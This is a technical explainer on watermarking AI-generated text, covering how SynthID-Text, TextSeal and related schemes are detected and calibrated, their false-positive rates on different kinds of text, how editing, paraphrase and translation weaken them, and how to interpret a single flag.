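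The noise-blending idea came from AI agents. In *AutoMark*, Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev (2026) had GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash invent watermarks and submit them to automatic tests. The researchers, from ETH Zurich, didn't create any of the three established methods in the comparison, but they were presenting the agents' inventions as improvements. These are their results for unedited English text at a false-positive rate of 1%. The last column shows how much the overlap in wording between answers differed from the unwatermarked model's.

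| Method | Detected, Llama-3.1-8B | Detected, Qwen3.8-27B | Change in overlap, Llama / Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 93% | 95% | 20% / 18% |
| SynthID-Text | 95% | 97% | 9.3% / 8.5% |
| TextSeal | 95% | 97% | 9.3% / 7.5% |
| RotationFirst (agent-designed) | 91% | 86% | 2.1% / 0.7% |

SynthID-Text and TextSeal perform almost equally here, even though TextSeal's detector used a language model. Gumbel-max reduces variety the most without detecting more watermarked text, despite its theoretical advantage. RotationFirst keeps nearly all the variety but misses more watermarked text, especially with Qwen.

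### Weaker layers in a tournament

The entropy limit also explains why SynthID-Text may benefit from weaker layers, which leave more entropy for later ones. *More Haste, Less Speed* (February 2026) weakens each layer by mixing its output with the distribution that entered it:

new distribution = λ × watermarked + (1 − λ) × unchanged

Both parts have the correct average, so the mixture is still non-distortionary. A λ of 1 gives the standard tournament. With 30 layers, 150-token passages and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, reducing λ to 0.8 raised detection from 75.1% to 79.7% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 73.1% to 78.8% for Mistral-7B. At 250 tokens the gains were only 0.7 and 1.7 points. The inventors of the modification ran these tests. The gain is promising for short passages, but some of it might have come from using more of the entropy, because the tests compared versions with the same number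 of layers, not the same variety.

### Quality and serving cost

Meta commissioned 6,000 human comparisons between answers watermarked with TextSeal and unwatermarked answers, using questions in English, Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Japanese. Three people judged each pair. The majority preferred the watermarked answer in 643 cases and the unwatermarked one in 620, with 4,737 ties. A statistical test ruled out a difference of more than 5 percentage points overall and in every language except Arabic, which narrowly missed the cutoff. Because the comparisons were with unwatermarked text, they can't show whether TextSeal's output reads better than SynthID-Text's.

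Readers may not notice faults in code. In *TextSeal*'s benchmarks, average coding accuracy was about two points lower with the watermark, and on one of the two tests the additional failures came from a missing import line. Accuracy varied by as much across repeat runs with other keys and random seeds, so the drop may be due to chance, but a provider of coding tools should test for it.

The same paper measured a sampling overhead of 0.1% for TextSeal and 0.4% for a ten-layer SynthID-Text on the 27-billion-parameter model, differences too small to decide the choice. Longer answers could add more computation than the sampling overhead. In the human study, the model used an average of 240 reasoning tokens with the watermark and 207 without it, a 16% increase. The researchers attribute this to sampling variation, but the increase appeared in all five languages, so it should be tested separately.

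SynthID-Text is a sensible default for a developer running an open model because its detection is competitive and the Transformers library includes it. A service that depends on speculative sampling has good reason to try TextSeal2 as well.

| Method | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Red-green lists | Simple, cheap, varied answers | Distorts the text even on average |
| Gumbel-max | Strong signal, very little computation | Repeats the same answer to the same prompt |
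| SynthID-Text | Varied answers, tested on live Gemini traffic | Weak with speculative sampling in Meta's test |
| textGrain | Direct control over variety | Slower sampling, no public code |
| TextSeal | Low serving cost, public code | Averaging two keys wastes signal |
| TextSeal2 | Best detection with speculative sampling | Results come from its own developers |

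## Testing a passage for the watermark

A SynthID-Text detector needs the passage, the watermarking key and the tokenizer, which is the software that splits text into the model's tokens. It needs neither the model nor the user's prompt. Detection takes five steps:

1. Split the passage into tokens with the tokenizer the model used.
2. For each token, hash the key with the four tokens before it to recover the seed for that position.
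3. Use the seed to compute the token's g-value in every layer.
4. Drop any token whose four-token context has already appeared in the passage.
5. Combine the remaining g-values into a score and compare it with a threshold.

The second step would fail with the wrong tokenizer. If the tokenizer split "overcast" into "over" and "cast", the contexts would change and the g-values would be unrelated to the ones used to choose the words. The detector also skips the first four tokens of a passage because they have no complete context.

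Dropping repeated contexts removes tokens that repeated context masking left unmarked and that therefore contribute only noise. It also stops the detector from counting one coincidence twice when a person repeats a phrase and the same g-values come up again.

### What one layer contributes

The simplest score is the mean of all the g-values, which is about 0.5 for text written without the key. As shown earlier, one tournament layer raises the expected value to 0.75 − 0.25c, where c is the chance that two candidates match. Since c is the sum of the squared token probabilities, or Σp², the formula can be rearranged to show the gain over chance:

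0.5 + (1 − Σp²)/4

The gain is zero when only one token is possible, and it can never exceed 0.25. In the weather example it is 0.159. When one token has a probability of 0.99 and one other token has the remaining 0.01, the gain is 0.005, so 32 such tokens add as much to the total as one word in the weather example.

Later layers add less evidence of the watermark because the earlier ones have concentrated the probability on fewer tokens. In the weather example, the fourth layer's gain has fallen to 0.125. Once a single token holds all the probability, each further layer's value is as random as a coin toss.

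A plain mean gives the near-random scores from later layers the same weight as those from the first layer. Omidi, Dong and Wang (2026) prove in *On Google's SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System* that detection by the mean therefore improves with more layers only up to a point and then declines. In their test with Gemma 7B, the true-positive rate peaked at around 28 layers and was down to 1% at 100. The theory explains a decline, but not one this large. If the extra layers had only added noise, the rate at 100 layers should still have been about 30%, so something else must have weakened the signal.

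### A worked test

Suppose the library comment has 204 tokens and no repeated contexts. The detector can score 200 of them, and with 30 layers that gives 6,000 g-values. Without a watermark each value is a fair coin toss with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the standard error of the mean is

0.5 / √6,000 = 0.00645

If the comment's mean is 0.52, then

z = (0.52 − 0.5) / 0.00645 ≈ 3.1

About one in 1,000 unwatermarked passages would score this high. The chance that this comment is unwatermarked is a different number, because it also depends on how common watermarked comments are.

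The test assumes that the 6,000 values are independent. This is reasonable for text written without the key, since the hash function gives unrelated values for each new combination of context, token and layer. The assumption fails if the detector keeps repeated combinations. If every scored token and its context occurred twice, there would be only 3,000 distinct values. The true standard error would then be 0.0091 and z would be 2.2, which one in 70 unwatermarked passages would reach.

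The threshold for the mean has to change with the length of the passage. For a false-positive rate of 1%, z must reach 2.33, which requires a mean of 0.530 for 50 scored tokens, 0.515 for 200 and 0.508 for 800. A threshold calibrated on long articles would therefore flag far too many short comments.

### Weighting the layers

Early layers hold more of the signal, so a detector can give them more weight. *TextSeal* computed z from a weighted mean, using weights that decline steadily from the first layer to the last and require no training.

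Weighting makes the score noisier because it relies on fewer values. With 30 layers and weights that fall evenly from 10 to 1, the standard error in the worked test rises by 11%, to 0.0072. Suppose the mean g-value declines evenly from 0.54 in the first layer to 0.50 in the last. The plain mean is still 0.52, but the weighted mean is 0.526, and z rises from 3.1 to 3.6. If every layer averaged 0.52, the same weights would lower z from 3.1 to 2.8.

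*WorldCup Sampling for Multi-bit LLM Watermarking* (2026) reports results that fit this account. The weighted mean did consistently better than the plain mean when the software used one set of g-values. The plain mean did better with two sets at once, probably because the signal faded less from layer to layer.

### The trained Bayesian detector

The third kind of score estimates the probability that a passage is watermarked. It starts from prior odds and updates them with each g-value. If c is again the chance that two candidates match, a g-value of 1 multiplies the odds in favour of a watermark by 1.5 − 0.5c, and a g-value of 0 multiplies them by 0.5 + 0.5c. In the first layer of the weather example, the multipliers are 1.32 and 0.68. When c is 1, both multipliers equal 1, so exhausted layers leave the odds unchanged. Omidi and colleagues prove that this detector, unlike the plain mean,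 never gets worse as layers are added.

The detector can't calculate c because it doesn't have the model's probabilities. Instead, it learns typical values of c from examples and refines them for each token using the g-values in earlier layers. Hugging Face tells developers to generate watermarked and unwatermarked outputs with their own model and train the detector on both. Several models can share a detector if they use the same tokenizer and the training set includes examples from all of them.

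Dathathri and colleagues found that the Bayesian score performed better than the mean scores and used it for most of their experiments. Their unwatermarked examples were answers written by people, whereas Hugging Face tells developers to use a model's unwatermarked output. Developers who follow those instructions should also test human writing, because a false positive does the most harm when a person wrote the text.

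The result is a score between 0 and 1, but it is the probability that a passage is watermarked only if watermarked passages are as common as they were in the training data. Suppose half the training passages were watermarked and a comment sent to a newspaper scores 0.9, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of the comments the newspaper receives are watermarked, the probability that this one is watermarked is about 8%.

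Google's detector returns "watermarked", "not watermarked" or "uncertain", based on two thresholds that the developer chooses. To illustrate with the mean score, suppose unwatermarked 200-token passages average 0.50 and watermarked ones 0.52, both with a standard error of 0.00645. An upper threshold of 0.515 would wrongly label 1% of unwatermarked passages as watermarked, and a lower threshold of 0.509 would wrongly label 5% of watermarked passages as not watermarked.

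| Verdict | Watermarked passages | Unwatermarked passages |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarked | 78% | 1% |
| Uncertain | 17% | 6% |
| Not watermarked | 5% | 93% |

With a single threshold at 0.515, the detector would have labelled 22% of the watermarked passages as unwatermarked. The middle verdict helps with borderline scores, but not when a whole category of text scores higher than the developer expected, because many of those passages will be above the upper threshold.

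### Does a trained detector control false positives?

*TextSeal* argues that the Bayesian score offers no principled way to guarantee, say, at most one false accusation in 10,000 documents. The mean and weighted mean are frequentist scores, so a formula gives the chance of each score when there is no watermark. This difference matters even more when someone searches a long document for watermarked paragraphs. Testing 1,000 stretches of text with an overall false-positive rate of 1% requires a rate of about one in 100,000 for each stretch. The z-test gives the cutoff for that rate (about 4.3), but measuring such a rare error directly would take hundreds of thousands of sample texts.

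Meta's researchers also report that the trained detector performed much worse on unfamiliar kinds of text. Their complaint that it isn't open source is harder to accept, because Hugging Face's Transformers library includes a Bayesian detector class and an example of how to train it.

A developer can calibrate a trained detector by scoring many unwatermarked passages and choosing the threshold that only 1% of them reach. Dathathri and colleagues set their thresholds this way. The method controls the error rate for the key in use, but only if future texts resemble the calibration texts.

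In *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, Dao, Wu and colleagues tested that condition in November 2026. They drew 1,000 keys for each watermark and, for most kinds of text, measured every key's false-positive rate on 10,000 unwatermarked passages of up to 1,000 tokens. They called a key bad if its rate exceeded 1.5% when the target was 1%. With 10,000 passages, a key that met the target would exceed 1.5% by chance less than once in 1,000 times.

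They tested two SynthID-Text detectors. One used the plain mean with the theoretical threshold. The other was the trained Bayesian detector, with a threshold calibrated separately for each key on 10,000 passages from C4, a large collection of web pages. The table shows some of their results.

| Kind of text | Mean score: average false-positive rate | Mean score: bad keys | Bayesian: average false-positive rate | Bayesian: bad keys |
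|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (C4, new sample) | 0.98% | 0% | 1.12% | 0% |
| Wikipedia | 0.99% | 0% | 0.40% | 0% |
| Scientific papers | 0.98% | 0.8% | 2.04% | 95.3% |
| Company emails | 0.98% | 2.1% | 10.69% | 100% |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.98% | 0% | 20.41% | 100% |
| Court opinions | 0.99% | 0.6% | 20.76% | 100% |
| Python code | 0.97% | 3.8% | 34.12% | 100% |

At a nominal false positive rate of 1%, the Bayesian detector wrongly flagged about a third of the code, while the mean score's false positive rate averaged between 0.97% and 0.99% for each of the eleven kinds of text in the study. Choosing a different key would not have fixed the Bayesian detector's errors on code, because it failed with all 1,000 keys.

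Its scoring formula suggests a likely cause. In unwatermarked text, 1s and 0s are equally common. If c is 0.5, a 1 multiplies the odds by 1.25 and a 0 multiplies them by 0.75, so one of each reduces the odds to 94% of what they were. The odds keep shrinking as more tokens are scored, so a passage with fewer scored tokens ends up with a higher score. Code is repetitive, so the detector drops more of its tokens. Under these assumptions, a threshold that flags 1% of passages with 1,000 scored tokens would flag about 10% of passages with 950. The z-test avoids the problem because it recalculates the standard error from the number of tokens it scores.

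If this is right, setting thresholds by the number of scored tokens instead of the length of the passage could fix part of the failure. A stricter threshold might also have reduced detection only slightly, since the detector caught practically all the watermarked 1,000-token passages at the study's threshold.

The result may not carry over exactly to Gemini or Claude. Dao and colleagues suspect that Google uses a version of the Bayesian detector but couldn't confirm it, and they had no access to texts that real users submit. They also trained the detector once and used it for every key. But they used a large calibration set and tested ordinary public documents, so a provider that quotes a 1% false-positive rate should say which kinds of text it tested.

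### Why some keys are worse than others

The mean score's average across keys is reassuring, but a provider's own key may still be bad. Even with the theoretical threshold, 3.8% of keys were bad on code and 5.1% were bad on one group of similar web pages.

The z-test's guarantee assumes a key drawn at random for each passage, but a provider uses the same key on everything, and documents share phrases. Suppose many code files open with the same software licence, which supplies 100 of the 1,000 scored tokens in each. About one key in 70 will give those 100 tokens a mean g-value of 0.52 or more. Such a key raises the false-positive rate for files containing the licence, from 1% to about 4% if the mean is exactly 0.52. Other keys give the licence a low mean and lower the rate below 1%, so the average over keys stays near 1%.

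Hashing four tokens of context limits this effect, since few four-token sequences are common in ordinary prose. Dao and colleagues tested this by varying the context length in simplified versions of the red-green and Gumbel-max detectors. On C4, 10% to 12% of keys were bad with one token of context, and none were bad with four. On code, about 2% to 3% were still bad with four. For SynthID-Text's mean score, a key's false-positive rate on one kind of text was almost unrelated to its rate on another, so a key that passes a test on emails may still be bad on code.

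### Choosing a key and calibration texts

Whoever runs the detector should test the actual key on every kind of text the detector will receive, and judge it by the worst result, not the average. A university would need essays from its own students, including non-native speakers, as well as code and lab reports if it plans to check those. The test passages should cover the same range of lengths as real submissions, and none should come from the detector's training set.

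The precision of such a test depends on the sample size. If the true rate is 1%, 10,000 passages will produce about 100 false flags, give or take 20, so 150 would be clear evidence of a higher rate. With 500 passages, the expected number is about five, and eight could easily occur by chance. A provider that tries several keys should use fresh passages to retest the one with the lowest rate, because the lowest of several measurements is usually low partly by chance.

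Calibration texts also go out of date. When Dao and colleagues calibrated on web pages from one year and tested on later years, the Bayesian detector degraded faster than any other text detector in the study, while the mean score hardly changed. Recent text is therefore better for calibration, but once a key is in use, recent text may contain its watermark. The safest time to collect a sample is just before a new key comes into use. Later samples need reliable evidence that the provider's own model didn't write them.

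When a false positive could lead to an accusation, Dao and colleagues recommend a theoretical test with a much stricter cutoff instead of thresholds that depend on calibration texts. For an overall false-positive target of α, the test is run at α²/4, which is 0.0025% for a target of 1%. If the false-positive rate averaged over all keys is 0.0025%, at most one key in 200 can have a rate above 0.5%, because more such keys would push the average higher. The chance of drawing one of those keys is therefore at most 0.5%, and the chance of a false flag from any other key is also at most 0.5%, so the overall chance of a false positive is at most 1%.

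No key was bad under this cutoff in any of the tests. The cutoff works with the mean and weighted mean detectors but not with the Bayesian detector, which has no theoretical false-positive rate to start from. Calibrating the Bayesian detector to the same level would take about 40,000 passages for each key, and the result would still depend on how closely those passages resemble future texts.

In the worked test, the stricter cutoff raises the required z from 2.33 to 4.06 and the required mean from 0.515 to 0.526, so the library comment, at 0.52, would no longer be flagged. For watermarked passages of 1,000 tokens, the mean score's true-positive rate fell only from 97.8% to 93.4%, but the drop is larger for shorter passages. A newspaper sorting comments might reasonably prefer the 1% threshold, while a university investigating a student should use the stricter one and accept that it misses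 more watermarked text.

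## How reliable detection is on unedited and edited text

Published true-positive rates for unedited watermarked text range from 1% to 100%. These rates depend on the model, the kind of text, its length, the detector and the false-positive rate, so they are comparable only if these conditions are similar.

### Results on unedited text

OpenAI's 80% detection rate for 200-token passages, cited earlier, came from text on psychology. At 400 tokens the rate was about 95%, according to Rijo. OpenAI described the rates for mathematics as "substantially lower" and cautioned that good results under ideal conditions don't guarantee reliable detection in everyday use.

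Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday tested SynthID-Text in its non-distortionary setting in *Watermarks Without Verification* (September 2026). Two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, answered 500 open-ended questions, and the detector scored each answer by the plain mean of its g-values. The researchers set a separate threshold for each length so that 1% of unwatermarked answers would reach it. At 200 tokens, the detector found 39% of each model's watermarked answers. At 400 tokens, it found 59% of Gemma's and 56% of Llama's.

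Two months earlier, Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, asked whether such a detector could provide evidence for a court. They also used SynthID-Text with Gemma-2-9B, but on passages of only 50 tokens. Their detector computed a weighted mean and returned "uncertain" for any score within 0.03 of 0.5. It flagged 6 of 30 watermarked passages and returned "uncertain" for the other 24.

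Sander and colleagues at Meta got much higher detection rates for SynthID-Text with ten layers, using Qwen3.5-9B to answer ELI5 questions at a temperature of 1. They also used a false-positive rate ten times lower.

| Test | Watermark and model | Text | Detector | False-positive rate | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | textGrain | Psychology | OpenAI's own | 1% (target) | 80% at 200 tokens, 95% at 400 |
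| Nemecek and colleagues | SynthID-Text, Gemma-2-9B | Open-ended answers | Plain mean | 1% | 39% at 200, 59% at 400 |
| Nemecek and colleagues | SynthID-Text, Llama-3.1-8B | Open-ended answers | Plain mean | 1% | 39% at 200, 56% at 400 |
| Tamim and Khan | SynthID-Text, Gemma-2-9B | Mixed topics | Weighted mean | 5.4% on controls | 20% at 50 |
| Sander and colleagues | SynthID-Text, Qwen3.5-9B | ELI5 answers | Plain mean | 0.1% | 54% at 100, 92% at 200 |

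### How much of the gap is length

A rough calculation shows how much of these differences comes from length. If the z-scores of watermarked passages have a standard deviation of 1, a detection rate of 39% at the 1% cutoff of 2.33 implies an average z-score of 2.05. The average grows with the square root of the length, so at 50 tokens it would be half as large, and the detector would flag about 10% of watermarked passages.

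Tamim and Khan's threshold was slightly looser. If their watermark had 30 layers, about 2.3% of unwatermarked 50-token passages would exceed the threshold by chance, and the predicted detection rate would rise to 17%. They observed 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 37%. Their low rate is therefore roughly what the September results predict for such short passages, and it provides little evidence about longer ones.

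The same calculation predicts a rate of 72% at 400 tokens, but Nemecek and colleagues measured only 56% to 59%. Some answers are probably so predictable that extra length adds little evidence. Length helps a great deal when the text is more varied. Sander and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B for answers of at least 800 words. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detectors for TextSeal and TextSeal2 detected at least 98% of these answers from the first 256 tokens and all of them from the first 512.

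Sander and colleagues detected 92% of SynthID-Text answers at 200 tokens. At their stricter false-positive rate, the cutoff is 3.09, so 92% detection implies an average z of 4.5. This is more than twice the September figure for the same length, so length can't explain the difference. An answer from the September study would need almost five times as many tokens to provide as much evidence.

### Model, temperature and detector

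Part of that gap may come from the models. Sander and colleagues ran their reconstruction of textGrain on three models with the same settings and detected 86% of 200-token answers from Llama-3.1-8B, 91% from Qwen3.5-9B and 71% from Qwen3.5-27B. The drop between the two Qwen models fits the suggestion by Dathathri and colleagues that larger models leave less entropy for a watermark. But that pattern didn't hold in the earlier AutoMark comparison, where SynthID-Text detection was slightly better with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model than with the much smaller Llama.

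Temperature has a larger effect, because a lower setting leaves less choice for the watermark key to influence. When Sander and colleagues lowered it from 1 to 0.7 on Qwen3.5-9B, textGrain detection fell from 91% to 55% at 200 tokens and from 65% to 22% at 100 tokens. A detection rate measured at 1 therefore doesn't apply to a product that runs at a low temperature.

The choice of detector matters most for short passages. Weighting tokens by entropy raised SynthID-Text detection from 54% to 72% at 100 tokens, but only from 92% to 98% at 200. Sander and colleagues estimated the entropy with the generating model, so an outside tester with a different model might gain less. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December 2026, reports detection rates of 91% to 95% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Mistral developed the watermark and the detector together, and reports that the detector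 is more powerful than earlier ones, including TextSeal's, and needs no calibration.

Small samples add further uncertainty. Nemecek and colleagues had about 1,000 unwatermarked answers from each model, so only about ten from each scored above the 1% threshold. A few unusual answers could have moved the threshold noticeably.

### Mathematics, code and other languages

Sander and colleagues also measured how much detection rates drop on mathematical text. They had Qwen3.5-9B solve problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, using speculative sampling, and set the false-positive rate for detection at 0.1%. The detection rate for SynthID-Text was 2% at 256 tokens and 19% at 2,048, compared with 41% on 200 tokens of ordinary prose with the same model and settings. Their reconstruction of textGrain had a detection rate of 1% on the first 256 tokens of mathematics. TextSeal2, the best method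 in the test, reached 41% at 2,048 tokens.

For code, Nemecek and colleagues had their two models write ten solutions to each of 364 programming problems. They measured the probability that a random watermarked solution would score higher than a random unwatermarked one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The results were 0.55 for Gemma and 0.57 for Llama, compared with 0.78 and 0.82 for prose.

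There was little room for the watermark in the code. Each watermarked solution had an unwatermarked counterpart generated from the same random seed, and between 25% and 31% of these pairs were identical, character for character. The solutions were also short, and fewer than 1% of Gemma's reached 200 tokens. Although the watermark was nearly undetectable, it lowered the share of Llama's solutions that passed their tests from 63.8% to 60.7%. Gemma's results showed no measurable loss.

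Detection on code can be better than this. Sander and colleagues detected 50% of SynthID-Text solutions to 500 Python problems within 256 tokens, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Their model and sampling settings probably left more choice of tokens, since SynthID-Text was also much easier to detect in the prose they generated. A provider therefore has to measure its detection rate for code on its own model, using the kinds of programs its users request.

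Results in English may not apply to other languages. Nemecek and colleagues cite evaluations in 11 languages that found uneven detection. textGrain's first author, Xiang Li, told *China Science Daily* that developers would have to retune settings such as the entropy budget for Chinese (樊, 2026, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*).

### The forensic study's false positives

Tamim and Khan's detector also flagged 10 of 184 control texts, or 5.4%. These were human-written texts paraphrased by another model, which had no watermark, so the flags were false positives. If several controls came from the same original, they weren't independent, and the reported confidence interval of 3.0% to 9.7% is too narrow.

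One flagged control, a standard typing-test sentence, scored 0.566. If the sentence had about a dozen tokens, the detector could score only eight of them. With 30 layers, that gives 240 g-values and a standard error of 0.032 for a plain mean, so chance alone would push about 18% of such sentences above 0.53. The earlier calculations for different lengths also suggest that a fixed threshold is unsuitable for texts this short. The error rate is a fair criticism of the tested configuration, but it doesn't show that SynthID-Text flags 5% of human writing.

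Tamim and Khan also treat the detector as unstable because moving the threshold by 10% changed 93.6% of its verdicts. But that moved the threshold of 0.5 by 0.05, and the scores of their watermarked passages covered a range of only about 0.07. Moving any threshold across most of the range of scores would change most verdicts. Measuring threshold changes in standard errors would give a more useful measure of stability.

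### Light edits

In a passage quoted by the United Nations University (UNU), Anthropic warns that Claude's watermark may not survive in text that is "heavily edited, paraphrased, translated, or mixed into other writing". Each of these changes affects a watermark differently, and even light edits have a measurable effect.

OpenAI tested light editing by replacing words with synonyms in 400-token passages. 樊 reports that detection fell from 92% to 66% when a tenth of the words changed, and to 17% when a quarter changed. Rates for 200-token passages would probably be lower. Sander and colleagues replaced tokens at random in 200-token answers from Qwen3.5-9B and found a similar decline.

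| Share replaced | textGrain, OpenAI's test (400 tokens, 1% false positives) | textGrain, Meta's reconstruction (200 tokens, 0.1%) | TextSeal2 (200 tokens, 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 91% | 92% |
| 10% | 66% | 63% | 64% |
| 20% | – | 24% | 27% |
| 25% | 17% | – | – |

Detection falls faster than the share of unchanged words because, with SynthID-Text's usual settings, each replaced token also spoils the evidence from the next four. If a share e of the tokens changes at random, the share of evidence that survives is

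(1 − e)⁵

This is 59% when a tenth of the tokens change and 24% when a quarter do. In the library comment's worked test, z would fall from 3.1 to about 1.8 in the first case and 0.7 in the second.

Ordinary revision may damage the watermark less than random replacement. Rewriting one 20-token sentence in a 200-token comment also disturbs the contexts of the next four tokens, but leaves about 88% of the evidence intact. The same number of random replacements would leave 59%. Anthropic has said that Claude's watermark survives light editing, which is plausible for a few corrections in a long answer. However, in OpenAI's results, changing one word in ten caused a substantial loss, so the claim depends on how much editing counts as light.

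### Paraphrase and translation

Paraphrasing changes the words and their contexts throughout a passage. When Sander and colleagues had a small language model paraphrase 200-token answers, detection fell from 91% to 5% for textGrain and from 92% to 6% for TextSeal2. They didn't test SynthID-Text this way.

Tamim and Khan tested SynthID-Text, and the detector no longer found the watermark in 58 of 59 paraphrases of passages it had originally flagged. All 59 paraphrases came from just six passages, so there were far fewer than 59 independent cases. In about 56 of the 58 losses, the verdict changed to "uncertain", not to "not watermarked". The original scores were barely above the threshold, so a small drop could change the verdict. The result is convincing evidence that paraphrasing weakens detection, but the 98.3% loss rate is a poor estimate of how often paraphrasing would defeat detection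 of a long, strongly watermarked answer.

The score rose after paraphrasing in 18.6% of all SynthID-Text runs. Tamim and Khan call this a paradox, but chance is a simpler explanation. If a paraphrase removes the watermark from a 50-token passage, its new score varies randomly around 0.5 and will sometimes exceed an original score that was only slightly above 0.5.

Tamim and Khan also cite an earlier robustness study by Liang and colleagues, in which the true-positive rate for SynthID-Text fell from 99.8% on unedited text to 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing. With a stronger paraphrasing model, the rate was below 30% for all ten watermarking methods in the study. Detection depends on how much the text is rewritten, so a single figure for "paraphrased text" has little meaning.

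In the same study, translation lowered the detection rate for SynthID-Text more than moderate paraphrasing did, to 23.2%. Translation replaces nearly all the tokens that carried the evidence, and Nemecek and colleagues conclude from the published research that text watermarks of this kind don't survive it. A newspaper can therefore expect to miss most chatbot-written comments that a person then translated with an unwatermarked tool.

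### Watermarked passages in human writing

Adding human writing leaves the watermarked words intact but lowers the mean score of the whole text. Suppose someone pastes the library comment, with its 200 scored tokens and mean of 0.52, into a human-written letter of 800 scored tokens. The combined text will have a mean of about 0.504 and a z of about 1.4, compared with 3.1 for the comment alone.

The detector can instead search the letter for a watermarked stretch. Sander and colleagues test overlapping stretches of increasing length. This takes about 4n/L tests, where n is the number of tokens in the document and L is the number in the shortest stretch. For 1,000 tokens and a minimum of 50, that is about 80 tests. Keeping the overall false-positive rate at 1% requires a z of 3.66 in each test, so the search would miss the comment even if one stretch matched it exactly. A 400-token insertion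 with the same mean would have a z of 4.4, which exceeds that threshold.

Watermarked and unwatermarked text also mix when a person asks a chatbot to improve their own writing. The result may be partly watermarked, depending on how freely the model reworded it. Nemecek and colleagues found few published error rates for such text, although providers could measure them with few resources. This is a serious gap because people often use chatbots this way.

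People can also forge watermarks, so a positive result is evidence that a text contains the pattern, but it doesn't prove that the provider's model wrote it. An investigator needs other evidence, such as drafts or account records, before attributing the text to a model or accusing a person of using one.

### A test plan for a detector

A newspaper or university that wants to rely on a detector should test it on the texts it receives, and will need the provider's help to do so. Nemecek and colleagues want providers to release matching outputs with and without the watermark, a detector that reports scores, and the watermark's settings, including any entropy cutoff below which the software leaves tokens unmarked. Otherwise, a provider could turn the watermark off for most code without anyone noticing.

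1. Record the model version, temperature, watermark settings and detector version. Choose the thresholds before scoring any watermarked test passages, and decide what detection rate would be good enough for the intended use.

2. Measure false positives with the deployed key on separate unwatermarked texts, as described earlier. Include human writing, output from other models and paraphrased versions of both. For comparisons between methods, Sander and colleagues scored 10,000 unwatermarked answers under ten keys, which left about 100 results beyond the 0.1% threshold instead of ten. This makes the threshold steadier, but it can't show whether the deployed key is a bad one.

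3. Generate at least 1,000 watermarked passages for each important combination of subject, language and length, using a different prompt for each. If the true rate is near 50%, this gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, compared with 18 for a sample of 30. Use realistic lengths, and don't exclude short answers just because the detector finds them difficult.

4. Score the same passages before and after editing, with the thresholds unchanged. Ask people to make ordinary revisions, and record the share of tokens they change. Test paraphrases, translations and mixtures with human writing separately. For mixtures, vary both the length of the watermarked part and its share of the document.

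5. Report the detection rate as a share of all the watermarked passages, including those the detector missed before editing. A second figure can show how many of the initially detected passages it still found. Count "uncertain" verdicts separately, and don't treat ten paraphrases of one passage as ten independent results.

6. Judge the detector on the results that match its intended use. If most of a newspaper's comments are 80 tokens long, a high detection rate on 400-token answers is no reason to adopt it. A university checking long essays could reasonably give that result more weight, provided the detector also works on essays that students have revised.

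## What to conclude from a positive or negative result

Error rates measure a detector's performance across many texts, but a teacher, editor or investigator often has to judge a single text. The meaning of one result depends on those error rates and on how common watermarked text is among texts of the same kind.

### What one flag is worth

Suppose a detector scores 1,000 texts with a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. In the last row of the table, the true-positive rate is only 17%, OpenAI's figure for passages in which a quarter of the words had changed.

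| Watermarked texts | True-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 80% | 400 | 5 | 99% |
| 10 | 80% | 8 | 9.9 | 45% |
| 10 | 17% | 1.7 | 9.9 | 15% |

Calculating with odds gives the same answers and works for any starting share of watermarked texts. A flag multiplies the odds that a text has the watermark by the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate, which is 80 in the first two rows. If 1% of texts have the watermark, a flag raises the odds from 1 to 99 to 80 to 99, which is a probability of about 45%. For 50-token passages, the true-positive rate may be only about 10%. Even if the false-positive rate is still 1%, a flag on such a short text multiplies the odds by only 10, so it is weaker evidence.

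The starting odds depend on why someone tested the text. A teacher who screens a whole class can start from a rough estimate of the share of essays that are watermarked. An editor who tests an article because two of its references don't exist has reason to start higher. The flag can't be used to set the starting odds, or the calculation would count it twice.

A wrong false-positive rate can mislead just as badly. Dao and colleagues measured a rate of 10.7% on company emails, instead of the intended 1%. At 10.7%, if 1% of emails had the watermark and the detector found 80% of those, only 7% of flagged emails would actually have the watermark.

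Repeated testing makes a false flag more likely. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of essays written without AI, a student who writes 20 such essays has an 18% chance of at least one false flag, assuming the errors are independent. Testing one such essay with five providers' detectors, each with the same error rate, gives about a 5% chance of at least one false flag. Anyone who reports a flag should therefore also report how many tests they ran.

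### Why a positive result doesn't identify the author

Even a correct flag shows only that a model probably wrote or edited the text. Anthropic acknowledges that a watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited.

If a researcher writes a paper in Spanish and asks Claude to translate it into English, Claude chooses every English word, so the paper may carry as strong a watermark as one Claude composed from a short prompt. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of press releases that people draft and Claude only translates or cleans up.

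Proofreading should leave a much weaker mark, and Anthropic says the corrections may be too few to register. But in *Watermark in the Classroom*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that even narrow instructions can leave a detectable signal. They asked small open models to correct only spelling and grammar in student essays, without changing the wording or style. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of unwatermarked texts, the detector flagged 4% of the original essays and 25.5% of the corrected ones.

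At those rates, if 1,000 students all followed the rules and 300 of them used permitted grammar help, there would be about 105 flags, about 77 of them for those 300 students. Many of those 77 flags would correctly identify a watermark even though the student had not cheated. The exact rate may not apply to Claude, because the main experiments used Gumbel-max watermarking and a small model that may have made more changes than it was asked to.

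A person can also add to a text after the model generates it. If the detector flags a long article, an editor may still have written its one defamatory sentence, and a single sentence is too short to test separately. Quotations cause a similar problem, since a student who copies assignment questions from a teacher's chatbot-written handout could carry the watermark into the essay.

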